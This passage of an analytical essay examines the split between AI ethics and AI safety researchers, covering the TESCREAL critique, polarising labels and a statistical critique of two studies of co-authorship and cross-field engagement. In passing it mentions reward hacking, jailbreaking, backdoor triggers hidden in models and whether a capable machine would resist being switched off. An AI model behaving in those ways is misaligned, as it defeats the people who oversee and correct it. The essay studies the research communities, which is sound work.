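All three theories make it tempting to ignore an opponent's reasons. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to analyse the reasons guests gave in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The models broke each guest's argument into current facts, forecasts, definitions, claims about causes and judgements of value. On extinction, guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

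That is some evidence that the dispute is not entirely tribal, though a person's group may still influence which forecast they believe. Speakers also left 42.5 per cent of the value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. Because the podcast tends towards science and technology, the finding probably applies better to arguments between safety researchers and optimists than to arguments with AI ethics researchers.

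### Five questions and 32 combinations

An opinion about AI includes answers to at least five separate yes-or-no questions. Those questions allow at least 32 combinations of answers, but people usually argue as if there were about two.

| Question | Stereotype of AI safety | Stereotype of AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Are AI systems highly capable? | Yes | No |
| Is extinction plausible? | Yes | No |
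| Do present harms come first? | No | Yes |
| Are the companies sincere about the dangers? | Yes | No |
| Should development slow down? | Yes | Yes |

The first three rows follow the stereotypes that Bristow and colleagues describe, and the last two are rougher. If each question divided people evenly and the answers were independent, each combination of answers would attract about 3 per cent of people, and the two in the table would together cover about 6 per cent. If sorting were complete, everyone would hold one of those two combinations, and a person's opinion of chatbots would show whether they believed Sam Altman's warnings.

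Some correlation between people's views is reasonable even if they aren't sorting into camps. Someone who finds current systems weak has less reason to expect extinction soon. But the quality of a chatbot is a poor guide to whether an executive means what he says, so a strong correlation between people's views on those two questions would be better evidence of sorting.

Several well-known people hold combinations of views that their reputations don't suggest. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, is now one of longtermism's fiercest critics. Yet Torres has written that if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". According to Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky, one of Torres's main targets, wants an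 indefinite pause too.

LeCun agrees with many ethics researchers that language models are weak and fears of extinction overblown, but he wants development to continue. Gary Marcus also doubts the models and the extinction forecasts, yet he signed the pause letter. Sam Bowman has worked on both algorithmic bias and safety. Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, as many safety advocates do, but he distrusts AI companies as much as anyone in AI ethics does. Either camp could quote any of them in its support on some questions.

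### Why job losses fit neither camp

Mass unemployment is a good test of the two stereotypes because people on both sides worry about it for incompatible reasons. Machines that can do most paid work must be highly capable, which is the safety side's answer to the first question. Safety researchers often expect such machines, since a system able to outwit its makers could presumably do ordinary jobs too. The heads of AI companies also predict huge job losses. *Warnings Ignored*, a 2026 blog post sympathetic to Timnit Gebru, lists Altman, Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, among those who do.

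Critics of the industry count lost jobs as a harm that has already begun. Prospect's essay lists job displacement alongside stolen intellectual property and the energy used by data centres. Many critics think a machine can replace a worker without being good at the job. An employer may believe a sales pitch, or may use AI as a respectable excuse to cut wages. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make this kind of argument in their book *The AI Con* (2025).

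In 2023, for example, the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, announced soon after its helpline staff voted to unionise that it would close the helpline. It planned to keep offering a chatbot but took it offline when users reported that it had given them dieting advice.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If AI does the work well, service quality should hold up and employers should have little need to rehire. If it does the work badly, customers should notice and some employers should hire people back. Both could happen in different occupations in the same year. Permanent unemployment would call for some way of sharing the machines' profits, while replacing workers with AI that does the job badly calls for stronger unions and minimum standards of service.

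People who agree on a forecast can still disagree about what follows from it. Koçak and colleagues compare Altman with the investor Ray Dalio, both of whom expect AI to eliminate jobs. The two disagree about whether a few people will take most of the gains and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. Evidence could settle those questions. They also disagree about whether the change is worth the instability and whether government should act if the average person benefits. Those are questions of value, so more data probably won't settle them.

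Employment also divides optimists from pessimists less sharply than extinction does. When Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones by different speakers, the conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs about extinction but only 37 per cent of the pairs about employment. An optimist and a pessimist can both be right about employment, because one may be talking about new occupations and the other about the people who lose the old ones.

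People who accept the same forecast can still divide over why someone made it. When the head of an AI company says that his product will replace office workers, a safety researcher may take it as an honest warning, and a critic as a sales pitch to employers. Predicting that AI will destroy jobs doesn't by itself reveal which camp, if any, someone belongs to.

### What the labels do

Labels let people skip the five questions. Calling someone a "doomer" treats their estimate of a probability as a temperament. According to Prospect, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks humanity will go extinct if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. The same word covers both views, although a person who accepted Hubinger's figure would still expect humanity to survive the decade.

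Critics often pair "doomers" with "boosters", who promise that AI will bring great benefits. Bender and Hanna do this in the book they discussed with KQED. Prospect's essay argues that the two groups are hard to tell apart because both say the technology is immensely powerful. They do make similar claims about AI's capability, but some doomers want to ban the technology that boosters promote.

"Capability denier" is an insult for people who doubt what AI systems can do. It recalls climate change denial, so it implies that the evidence is settled and the doubter is acting in bad faith. Some doubters have been too dismissive. Bristow and colleagues report safety researchers' complaint that critics call language models "spicy autocorrect" without asking whether the models could become the basis of autonomous agents. Developers have since built such agents. But capability is probably the easiest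 of the five questions to test, and a good test would be more useful than the label.

The label "woke AI" makes an attempt to reduce bias look like a political programme. A developer who changes a hiring model so that it stops marking women down may think the change makes the model more accurate, while an opponent who uses the label treats it as ideology. In July 2025 President Trump used the phrase in the title of an executive order on the AI systems that federal agencies buy. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of Germans and Americans, started from the expectation that Republicans would oppose bias reduction for this reason. Labels may matter most when people consider remedies. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Democratic and Republican officials differed more over policy than over what AI would do.

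### The TESCREAL critique

"TESCREAL" is the most elaborate of these labels, and it comes with a historical argument. Gebru and Torres made the argument in full in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. The letters stand for seven movements or beliefs:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance themselves radically.
- **Extropianism:** an organised transhumanist movement of the 1990s.
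- **Singularitarianism:** a machine will soon improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence.
- **Cosmism:** people or their successors should spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- **Rationalism:** the community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason better.
- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism**, which supply the last three letters.

The acronym began as a way to save space, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation between the two authors. They kept meeting people who belonged to several of these movements at once. Nick Bostrom, for instance, had taken part in the extropian movement, helped found longtermism and worked closely with effective altruists.

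Their argument starts with the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve the population by influencing who had children. Some also hoped to create a species superior to humanity, which became the transhumanist ideal. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. From the 1970s onwards, genetic engineering and other new technologies seemed to make it possible to change individuals directly, without waiting generations. Torres calls this the second wave of eugenics.

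Gebru and Torres then connect transhumanism to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what a human mind can. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term in the 2000s, also wrote a cosmist manifesto. Gebru says she had expected only an indirect link between eugenics and AGI, and was surprised by how direct it was.

The paper's conclusion concerns harm to people alive now. According to DAIR's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the paper claims that racism, sexism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. The resulting systems, on this account, harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability. Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, says the paper instead proposes building systems with a well-defined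 purpose. Engineers can test a translation program against its purpose, but it is much harder to say what would fully test a machine meant to do everything.

On this view, "doomers" and accelerationists are two branches of one movement. Torres says that both want a future of digital minds, space colonies and immortality, and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone before then. Critics who hold this view therefore see a safety researcher as ideologically related to the companies she thinks she is resisting.

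In *Whose Safety?*, Ahmed et al. (2026) extend the argument, using the work of the philosopher Sylvia Wynter to claim that the "humanity" in these visions leaves out Black and other marginalised people. They say that anti-Blackness is itself a catastrophe, and that a field that looks for catastrophe only in the future has missed it.

Ozy Brennan, replying in a magazine close to effective altruism, accepts that the concept has some use. Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen disagree about almost everything, but both assume that AI will decide much of humanity's future and that human minds aren't unique. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both seem to a medieval peasant to be believers in liberal democracy. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to assume that anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all, since an effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI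 without wanting to become a posthuman.

Brennan also answers the charge that longtermists would sacrifice living people for a distant paradise. Torres takes much of the evidence from thought experiments, such as whether to torture one person to spare unimaginably many others a speck of dust in the eye. Moral philosophers of many kinds invent repugnant cases to test their principles, and Brennan finds little sign that effective altruists act on these. Large donors in the movement also pay for work that helps people now. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is factual, because people who expect AI to cause extinction within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

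Moral philosophy matters most when the chance of extinction is small. If the chance is one in two, nearly any moral view will make extinction a priority. At one in a million, whether it is a priority depends heavily on how much weight someone gives to people who may never exist.

The critique is stronger as intellectual history than as an argument about AI risk. An idea's origins can explain why its supporters overlook certain people, and they are a fair reason to ask who would benefit from AGI, but they don't show whether a capable machine would resist being switched off. Bristow and colleagues make a related point using the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a general concept, such as justice, and people's particular conceptions of it. Someone can reject a transhumanist conception of AI safety and still want AI to be safe. Bristow and colleagues add that the critics admit they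 are unsure how many AI researchers hold the TESCREAL beliefs.

For a while Andreessen proudly used the label for himself. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) reports that his Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList". Tajfel and Turner had described this response to an unflattering comparison decades earlier.

### Mutual complaints and who belongs to each side

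Gebru's complaint is partly about her own work. She told Truthdig's audience that people with these ideas were once on the fringe of AI, where she could avoid them. Now they have the money and build the leading systems, and she feels they are "preventing me from doing my job". Bristow and colleagues write that her side also accuses safety researchers of giving probabilities without evidence, drawing faulty analogies with nuclear weapons and belonging to a narrow elite.

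*Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes an interview in which Whittaker put the moral objection most clearly. She said that AI already threatens the lives of low-wage workers and others with little power, and that waiting for a danger that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the harm to everyone else doesn't matter yet. This is a strong objection to ignoring present harms, but it is much weaker against someone who works on both present harms and existential risk, or who expects a catastrophe to kill the poor as well.

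Safety researchers complain that critics answer them with ridicule. Bristow and colleagues found opponents calling their concerns pseudo-religious, a fetish and "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have instead of the real ones. Safety researchers also say that people have punished them socially and professionally for raising concerns in good faith. Some safety researchers compare working only on bias to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*, which ethics researchers could fairly call ridicule too.

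Bristow and colleagues show that these caricatures combine many separate questions. People also disagree about whether anyone can measure intelligence, whether open models are dangerous and how much control companies have over the direction of the technology. Each camp may tend toward certain answers even though its position doesn't imply them. Other loyalties also cut across the camps, such as those of the open-source community and of people outside rich countries.

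They also notice an odd difference over responsibility. Ethics researchers think the problem has social roots, which makes it hard to fix, yet they believe developers can do a lot about it. Safety researchers think the problem is technical, which should put it within developers' control, yet they often think competition between companies and countries leaves developers little choice. This may help explain the bitterness, because an ethics researcher can easily take talk of an unstoppable race as an excuse.

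Their paper is a better guide to what the complaints are than to how common they are, because it is not a survey. The authors withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check every example. They believe the press and social media exaggerate the conflict, but they didn't measure that either.

Nobody seems to have counted who belongs to each community. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* says that many leading ethics researchers are women, people of colour or LGBTQ, but also that there is no census. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers describe the safety community as mostly highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds.

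The closest figures on the demographics of AI safety researchers come from a 2020 survey of effective altruists by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which 71 per cent of respondents were male and 76 per cent were white. But the respondents were volunteers, many effective altruists have nothing to do with AI, and many safety researchers are not effective altruists. Computer science is also mostly male, so a fair comparison would need figures for the whole field.

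Kahan's 2007 paper tried to explain why white men in America tend to worry less than other people about many hazards. The AI safety community is usually described as made up largely of white men, yet it is the group most alarmed about existential risk from AI. If that description is roughly right, the community doesn't fit the simplest version of Kahan's theory. But his explanation rested on worldviews and social roles, so it may still fit, because a safety researcher's reputation may depend on taking the danger seriously.

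## How far apart the researchers are

People with different employers and donors can still read one another's papers or write together. Two studies have tried to measure how often AI ethics and AI safety researchers do so. Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at whether papers in one field discuss the other. Both found a gap between the fields, and the evidence for it is good. But Roytburg and Miller exaggerate how easily the remaining links between the fields could break, and neither study shows whether the gap is widening.

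### Sorting the papers and their authors

For their December 2025 study, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general and five cover language processing. The other three are FAccT and AIES, where much AI ethics research appears, and SaTML, a small conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Two of the largest conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, had not yet published their official 2025 proceedings, so the study has none of their papers from that year.

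To find relevant papers, they drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". In a trial on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords found 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers. But the keywords also wrongly matched many other papers, with false positive rates of 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics.

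They therefore used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a second filter. It classified the 11,831 papers that matched a keyword by whether safety or ethics was their main subject, based on their titles and abstracts. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's classifications, and each agreed with more than 90% of them.

Each paper's score is the number of safety keywords in it divided by the total number of safety and ethics keywords, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. A paper that scores 1 counts as purely about safety, one that scores 0 counts as purely about ethics, and any other counts as mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 per cent, were mixed. Each author's score was calculated in the same way from all their papers together.

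These scores reflect what people write about, not necessarily which community they belong to. The safety papers may include ordinary reliability work, and someone who builds a hate speech filter counts as an ethics author even if she has never been to FAccT. The study may understate the distance between the two communities because its groups include many people who belong to neither.

Roytburg and Miller built a network of authors in which two people have a tie if they wrote a paper together. They included only the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection, about 22 per cent of the total, because adding everyone with one paper would have made the network too sparse to analyse.

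### What 83 per cent means

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of ties in the author network joined two people in the same group, a measure called homophily. They give separate figures of 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors.

Each group's percentage is lower than the whole network's because a tie between a safety author and an ethics author counts once in the overall figure but lowers the figures for both groups. The three percentages would fit a network in which, out of every 1,000 ties, about 469 join two safety authors, 362 join two ethics authors and 169 join one of each. In that network, 831 of the 1,000 ties would stay within a group. Safety authors would take part in 638 ties, of which 469 (73.5 per cent) would be with other safety authors.

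The chance baseline for that figure depends on the size of the groups. Among the repeat authors, 27.0 per cent were purely safety, 22.0 per cent were purely ethics and 51.0 per cent were mixed. If they all had the same number of ties and chose their co-authors at random, about 7 per cent of ties (0.27 × 0.27) would be between two safety authors, about 5 per cent between two ethics authors and about 26 per cent between two mixed authors. Together these give a homophily of about 38 per cent. Without the mixed authors, safety would make up 55 per cent of the rest and ethics 45 per cent, and random choice would give a homophily of about 50 per cent.

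The 50 per cent baseline is the better one because the published percentages are consistent only if there are two groups, with no third, mixed group. If co-authors were paired at random, about half of co-authorship ties would cross between safety and ethics. Only 17 per cent do, which is about a third as many.

It is unclear how Roytburg and Miller handled the mixed authors. By their definition, a purely safety author has no paper in the collection with an ethics keyword, and a purely ethics author has none with a safety keyword. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author can't have written a paper in the collection together, because it would have to be purely about safety and purely about ethics at once. A network of only pure authors would therefore have 100 per cent homophily, so the 169 crossing ties must involve mixed authors whom the researchers put on one side or the other,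 although they give no rule for doing this. Their statement that over four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused" on one field can't be right as it stands.

Half of the repeat authors were mixed, which also makes it hard to see the researchers as two closed communities. About 9 per cent of people with only one paper in the collection were mixed, so many of those who keep publishing end up with both kinds of keyword in their work. But a single mention is enough to make an author mixed, so the group includes both someone with ten papers on jailbreaking and one mention of copyright and someone who divides her time equally between fairness and control. It would help to know how many of the 2,328 mixed authors divided their work fairly evenly.

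The 50 per cent baseline is probably too low as well, because the papers that link co-authors also determine whether each is labelled a safety or an ethics author. Suppose that every author wrote two papers, one of them with a colleague, and that a coin toss decided whether each paper was about safety or ethics. If the joint paper was about safety, each co-author's other paper would also be about safety half the time, making that person a safety author. Otherwise the person would have one paper of each kind, and another coin toss could settle the label. Each co-author would therefore have a 75 per cent chance of being labelled a safety author, and the two would get the same label 62.5 per cent of the time, although nobody had chosen a co-author by subject. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels or the ties, but neither method corrects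 for this. Homophily of 83 per cent is still well above 62.5 per cent, so there is still a preference for one's own side, but it is weaker than the comparison with 50 per cent suggests.

Comparing safety and ethics with other pairs of specialisms would be more informative than any of these calculations. People who work on translation also mostly write with each other, and that isn't usually considered a schism. Roytburg and Miller did not measure homophily for any other pair of fields, so their results don't show whether safety and ethics are further apart than neighbouring specialisms normally are.

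They also built a second network, in which two papers are linked if they share an author. Homophily there was lower, at 71.2 per cent. Working backwards as before gives about 250 links between two safety papers, 462 between two ethics papers and 288 between one of each in every 1,000. Slightly more links therefore join a safety paper to an ethics paper than join two safety papers. Chance would produce about 480 crossing links in 1,000, so the two fields are separated in this network too. The share of crossing links is as high as it is partly because one productive person can create many of them. Someone with ten papers in each field adds 100.

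### How many steps apart they are

Two researchers who have never worked together may share a co-author, which puts them two steps apart. Roytburg and Miller calculated the percentage of all possible author pairs that were within a given number of steps of each other.

| Steps or fewer | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
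| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random but kept the co-authorship ties unchanged, 21.5 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other. The real figure was 16.9 per cent, about a fifth lower, and a shortfall that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. An idea or introduction passed from co-author to co-author therefore has somewhat further to go if it starts in one field and ends in the other.

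The table also shows that, at five steps, an ethics author is less likely to reach another ethics author than to reach a safety author, a surprising result that the researchers don't discuss. Ethics research may be more scattered, with small teams in law, philosophy and social science that seldom share members. A long route between two people is poor evidence of a rift between their fields if people within one of those fields are even further apart. By seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for same-field pairs shrinks to one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

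The network also misses many real connections. It includes only papers on safety or ethics, so two people who once wrote about speech recognition together may appear unconnected. It also leaves out journals, workshops that don't publish proceedings, company reports and preprints. These omissions make everyone look further apart than they are, and may not affect the two fields equally.

### Whether a few people hold the fields together

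Roytburg and Miller claim that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people and would collapse without them. They traced the shortest route between each safety author and each ethics author, and found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors were on 58.0 per cent of these routes. They then removed the authors with the most ties and measured again.

To see how much of this was due to the division between safety and ethics, they made two kinds of random network. In one, they kept the ties but shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels. In the other, each author had the same number of ties, but to different people.

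| Authors removed | Share of routes through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| 0 | Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | Top 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 | Top 5% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | Top 5% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The column for shuffled labels weakens the claim considerably. Even with meaningless labels, the top 1 per cent of authors were on 52.9 per cent of the routes, because short routes in a network like this run through the people with the most co-authors. The division between safety and ethics adds about five percentage points for the top 1 per cent of authors and less than two for the top 5 per cent. These differences are statistically significant but small. The gap with the rewired network is larger, but rewiring also breaks up ordinary research groups, so that comparison doesn't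 isolate the effect of the division.

An even simpler explanation for the supposed collapse is that the top 1 per cent is about 46 people, so removing the 100 authors with the most ties can easily remove all of them. The share of routes running through them then falls to zero, as it does in both random networks, even if safety and ethics authors can still reach one another.

Roytburg and Miller write that connectivity fell much faster in the real network than in the random networks, but their own figures for the top 5 per cent show that it fell more slowly. Removing 200 authors reduced the share by 37 points in the real network, 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points with rewired ties.

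Another of their results is better evidence that people with many co-authors account for more than their share of the ties between the fields. Homophily in the author network, the share of ties that stay within a field, rose from 83.1 to 85.8 per cent when they removed the 100 best-connected authors, and to 90.7 per cent when they removed 400. Some of these authors are probably heads of large laboratories who put their names on students' work in both subjects, and in those cases the students may never have met. But even without the 400 best-connected authors, about one tie in eleven still crossed between the fields.

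The evidence supports two of the study's findings. Researchers coauthor papers with people from their own side much more often than they would by chance, and the chains of coauthors connecting the two sides are somewhat longer than they would be if researchers were assigned to sides at random. The evidence doesn't support describing the links between the sides as extremely fragile.

### Whether papers discuss the other field

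Researchers can take an interest in each other's work without writing together. In a study published in March 2026 and since revised, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of 3,555 papers, split almost evenly between ethics and safety. They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales, engagement and integration. Engagement is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration is how far it combines both fields' concerns in one framework. Combining high or low scores on the two scales gives four modes.

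| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,392 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4 per cent of the papers. These are mostly narrow technical or empirical studies, and the two fields often use the same word in them to mean different things. In one paper, "alignment" refers to the directions in which a model's internal settings change during training, and in another to how closely a model's decisions match people's.

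Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's example of coexistence is a project based on the principle that developers should not be the only ones to decide how language models behave. The project had members of the public deliberate about how models should behave and used the results to align one. This combines a typical ethics method with a typical safety goal, but the project's paper barely covers what worries safety researchers. As an example of bridging, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give Prunkl and Whittlestone's argument that "near-term" and "long-term" conflate several choices. Their example of confrontation is an ethics paper that calls loss of control "an extremely premature set of concerns", on the grounds that an AI system would have to work before it could work too well.

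Confrontation is more common in ethics papers (26 papers, or 1.48 per cent) than in safety papers (6 papers, or 0.34 per cent). Safety papers make up 38 of the 59 bridging papers and, going by the study's percentages, 48 of the 72 coexistence papers. About 75 per cent of ethics papers never mention safety as a field, while about 60 per cent of safety papers never mention ethics.

An ethics researcher might object that it is easy for the better-funded field to be gracious, or that a sentence about fairness in an introduction takes little effort. The second objection has some support, since many of the safety papers that mention ethics still count as disengaged. But the figures don't fit the complaint that only safety researchers ignore the other side.

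### What counts as disengagement and confrontation

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as refusing to engage with the other side, or withdrawing from it. Their scoring instructions are broader, and give the lowest engagement score to any paper that never addresses the other field as a field, even if it uses that field's methods. A paper on a new way to measure fairness in lending would count as disengaged, though its author had no reason to bring up superintelligence. Most papers in any field don't discuss neighbouring fields. So 95.4 per cent is a good estimate of the share of papers that don't discuss the other field, but it doesn't show that the people who wrote them were unwilling to.

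Disengaged papers also share some subject matter with the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed the risks and remedies that each field studies, then labelled every paper using both lists. In disengaged ethics papers, 17 per cent of the labels came from the safety list, and in disengaged safety papers, 28 per cent came from the ethics list. Researchers can therefore work on the same problem as the other field without mentioning that field.

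The term "radical confrontation" overstates what the study counts. The definition refers to efforts to discredit the other side, but the study counts papers that discuss the other field's positions at length without combining them with their own. One of the safety examples is a philosophical reply to the claim that language models can't have beliefs. It says that the arguments for that claim "rest on a mistake", which is an ordinary thing to write in a philosophical disagreement. The term is a much better fit for an ethics paper that warns policymakers against "speculative fiction masquerading as expertise".

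Even papers outside the disengaged group seldom reject a concern outright. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to record the position these 163 papers took each time they discussed a particular risk or remedy in detail. Across 1,254 instances, the papers endorsed the risk or remedy 71 per cent of the time, endorsed it with reservations or conditions 26 per cent of the time, and contested it 1.4 per cent of the time. Nobody checked this coding independently, and a paper that accepts a risk may still disparage the people who study it. The findings still suggest that the open contempt in the quarrels of 2023 is rare in formal publications.

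### How far to trust the classification

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Luna scored each paper using written definitions of the two scales, and had to supply quotations and reasons along with its scores. Humans also scored 272 papers as a check. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when the raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

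At first, kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which most researchers would call moderate at best. After a revision in the light of the model's reasons, it rose to 0.68 and 0.62. The later figures are respectable, but they are no longer a fully independent check, because a fluent explanation can persuade a person to accept a doubtful score. (The 0.925 that Roytburg and Miller report as a kappa for their two human raters is not comparable. It equals the plain share of cases on which they agreed, 111 out of 120, and so makes no allowance for luck.)

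Errors matter more for the small categories than for the large one. If the model misclassified just 2 per cent of the disengaged papers, it would wrongly put about 68 papers in a group of only 163. The split between bridging and confrontation is especially uncertain because it depends on the integration score, which had lower agreement. The main result is much less sensitive to such errors. Even if the model missed as many papers outside the disengaged group as it found, more than 90 per cent of the collection would still be disengaged.

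The difference between the fields is harder to interpret because their papers came from different kinds of sources. The ethics papers all came from AIES and FAccT, which welcome social scientists and philosophers, who often criticise other people's assumptions. Most of the safety papers (1,397 out of 1,780 in an earlier version of the study) came from the websites of AI companies, research groups and individual researchers. Many of these report experiments, and an engineer describing a new training method has less reason to criticise anyone.

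The collection also leaves out the places where each side is most likely to be harsh. It has no blog posts, so it misses the arguments on LessWrong, and it doesn't cover ethics papers in journals, such as Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL in *First Monday*. These figures probably understate confrontation on both sides, and the fourfold difference between them might not hold in a collection that covered both fields in the same way.

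Someone who publishes at an ethics conference isn't necessarily part of the ethics community, either. Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper is in the ethics half of the collection because it appeared at AIES, but Prunkl worked at Bostrom's institute. Some of the 21 bridges that the study credits to ethics may therefore be the work of safety researchers.

### Whether the gap has changed

Neither study shows whether the two groups have moved closer together or further apart over time. Roytburg and Miller counted safety and ethics papers for each year, but they calculated homophily and the routes between authors for all six years together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't break their four modes down by year.

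They do report that the two fields' writing has become more alike. They used software that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average similarity between ethics and safety papers from the same year rose over time. Safety papers moved towards the typical ethics paper, but ethics papers did not shift towards the typical safety paper in the same way.

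The growing similarity between the two fields' abstracts could mean that safety researchers have taken up more of the subjects that ethics researchers care about. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that researchers increasingly use AI to help them write, which may make all scientific prose sound the same. Both fields have also had chatbots to write about since 2022, and papers on the same subject will look similar even if their authors have had no contact. The abstracts could therefore have become more similar whether contact between the fields increased, decreased or stayed the same.

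Safety research has grown so fast that a trend in homophily would be hard to interpret without a new baseline for every year. *Whose Safety?*, the 2026 paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, reports that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. The fastest growth was between 2023 and 2024, from 160 papers to 580. Ethics papers increased from 318 to 1,213 over the same period and stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of the total, so the growth in safety papers did not displace ethics at these conferences.

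The relative size of the two fields affects how many ties would stay within a field by chance. In 2020 about nine in ten of these papers were about ethics. If each paper stood for one author and authors chose one another at random, about 83 per cent of ties would have stayed within a field, because so few people worked in safety. By 2025 the fields were nearly equal in size, and the same calculation gives 50 per cent. If homophily were 83 per cent in both years, the raw figure would show no change, even though the fields had gone from being no more separate than chance would produce to being a good deal more so.

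An average across AI ethics can also hide differences within the field. *Whose Safety?* found that research on racial harm made up 5 to 7 per cent of ethics papers every year and appeared mostly at three conferences where safety researchers publish very little. The four general machine-learning conferences, which carry most of the safety research, had only 30 papers on race among 3,307 on safety or ethics. Someone who studies fairness as a mathematical problem may meet safety researchers every year, while someone who studies policing in black neighbourhoods may never meet them. If the mathematical group grew faster, ethics and safety would seem to be coming together even though nothing had changed for the researchers furthest apart.

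The existing data would be enough to work out a trend. Roytburg and Miller know the year of every paper in their network, so they could calculate homophily for each year and compare it with that year's baseline. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their labelled collection, so anyone could count the four modes by year. That count would be less useful, because it would spread 163 papers over at least eight years, leaving about twenty a year for coexistence, bridging and confrontation combined.

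## Why the separation reduces joint work, and what has been tried

AI ethics and AI safety researchers write papers together less often than chance would predict. This separation does harm only if each field has methods or results that the other needs and doesn't get. People who study the divide suggest several ways the separation could cause harm, most of them plausible but unmeasured.

### How useful work could go missing

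A researcher who crosses to the other field may lose standing in her own. Bruce Schneier experienced something like this when he had to explain why he signed the extinction statement. Roytburg and Miller write that crossing carries a high social and professional penalty, but their co-authorship records show only how many people cross, not whether those people lose friends, jobs or grants. So many authors in the records had used both fields' keywords that the penalty can't deter everyone. Measuring it would require following researchers who cross and comparing their later careers with those of similar colleagues who don't.

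The two fields also use the same words for different work. A person denied a loan needs an explanation they can act on, such as how much less they would have to borrow to be approved. Ethics researchers study whether companies give such explanations and whether the explanations help. Many safety researchers want to know which parts of a model's internal machinery produce an answer, so that people can monitor or change them. Both groups may call this explaining a model, but a method that works for one can be useless to the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that, among the papers they collected, only those on ethics used words for injustice and for recourse against automated decisions, and only those on safety used words for catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks, in which somebody hides a trigger in a model. Nobody has shown that the differences in vocabulary themselves stop people from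 working together.

Reviewers may reject a paper because it relies on the other field's kind of evidence. For example, a study based on interviews with twenty warehouse workers might do badly at a machine-learning conference where reviewers expect a benchmark. Nobody seems to have counted such rejections, but researchers do apply similar filters when they survey a field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) covers mainly peer-reviewed papers and leaves out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had sensible reasons and admit that the omission matters, but it excluded much of what safety researchers consider their best thinking. Sending the same manuscripts to reviewers from both fields could test for bias.

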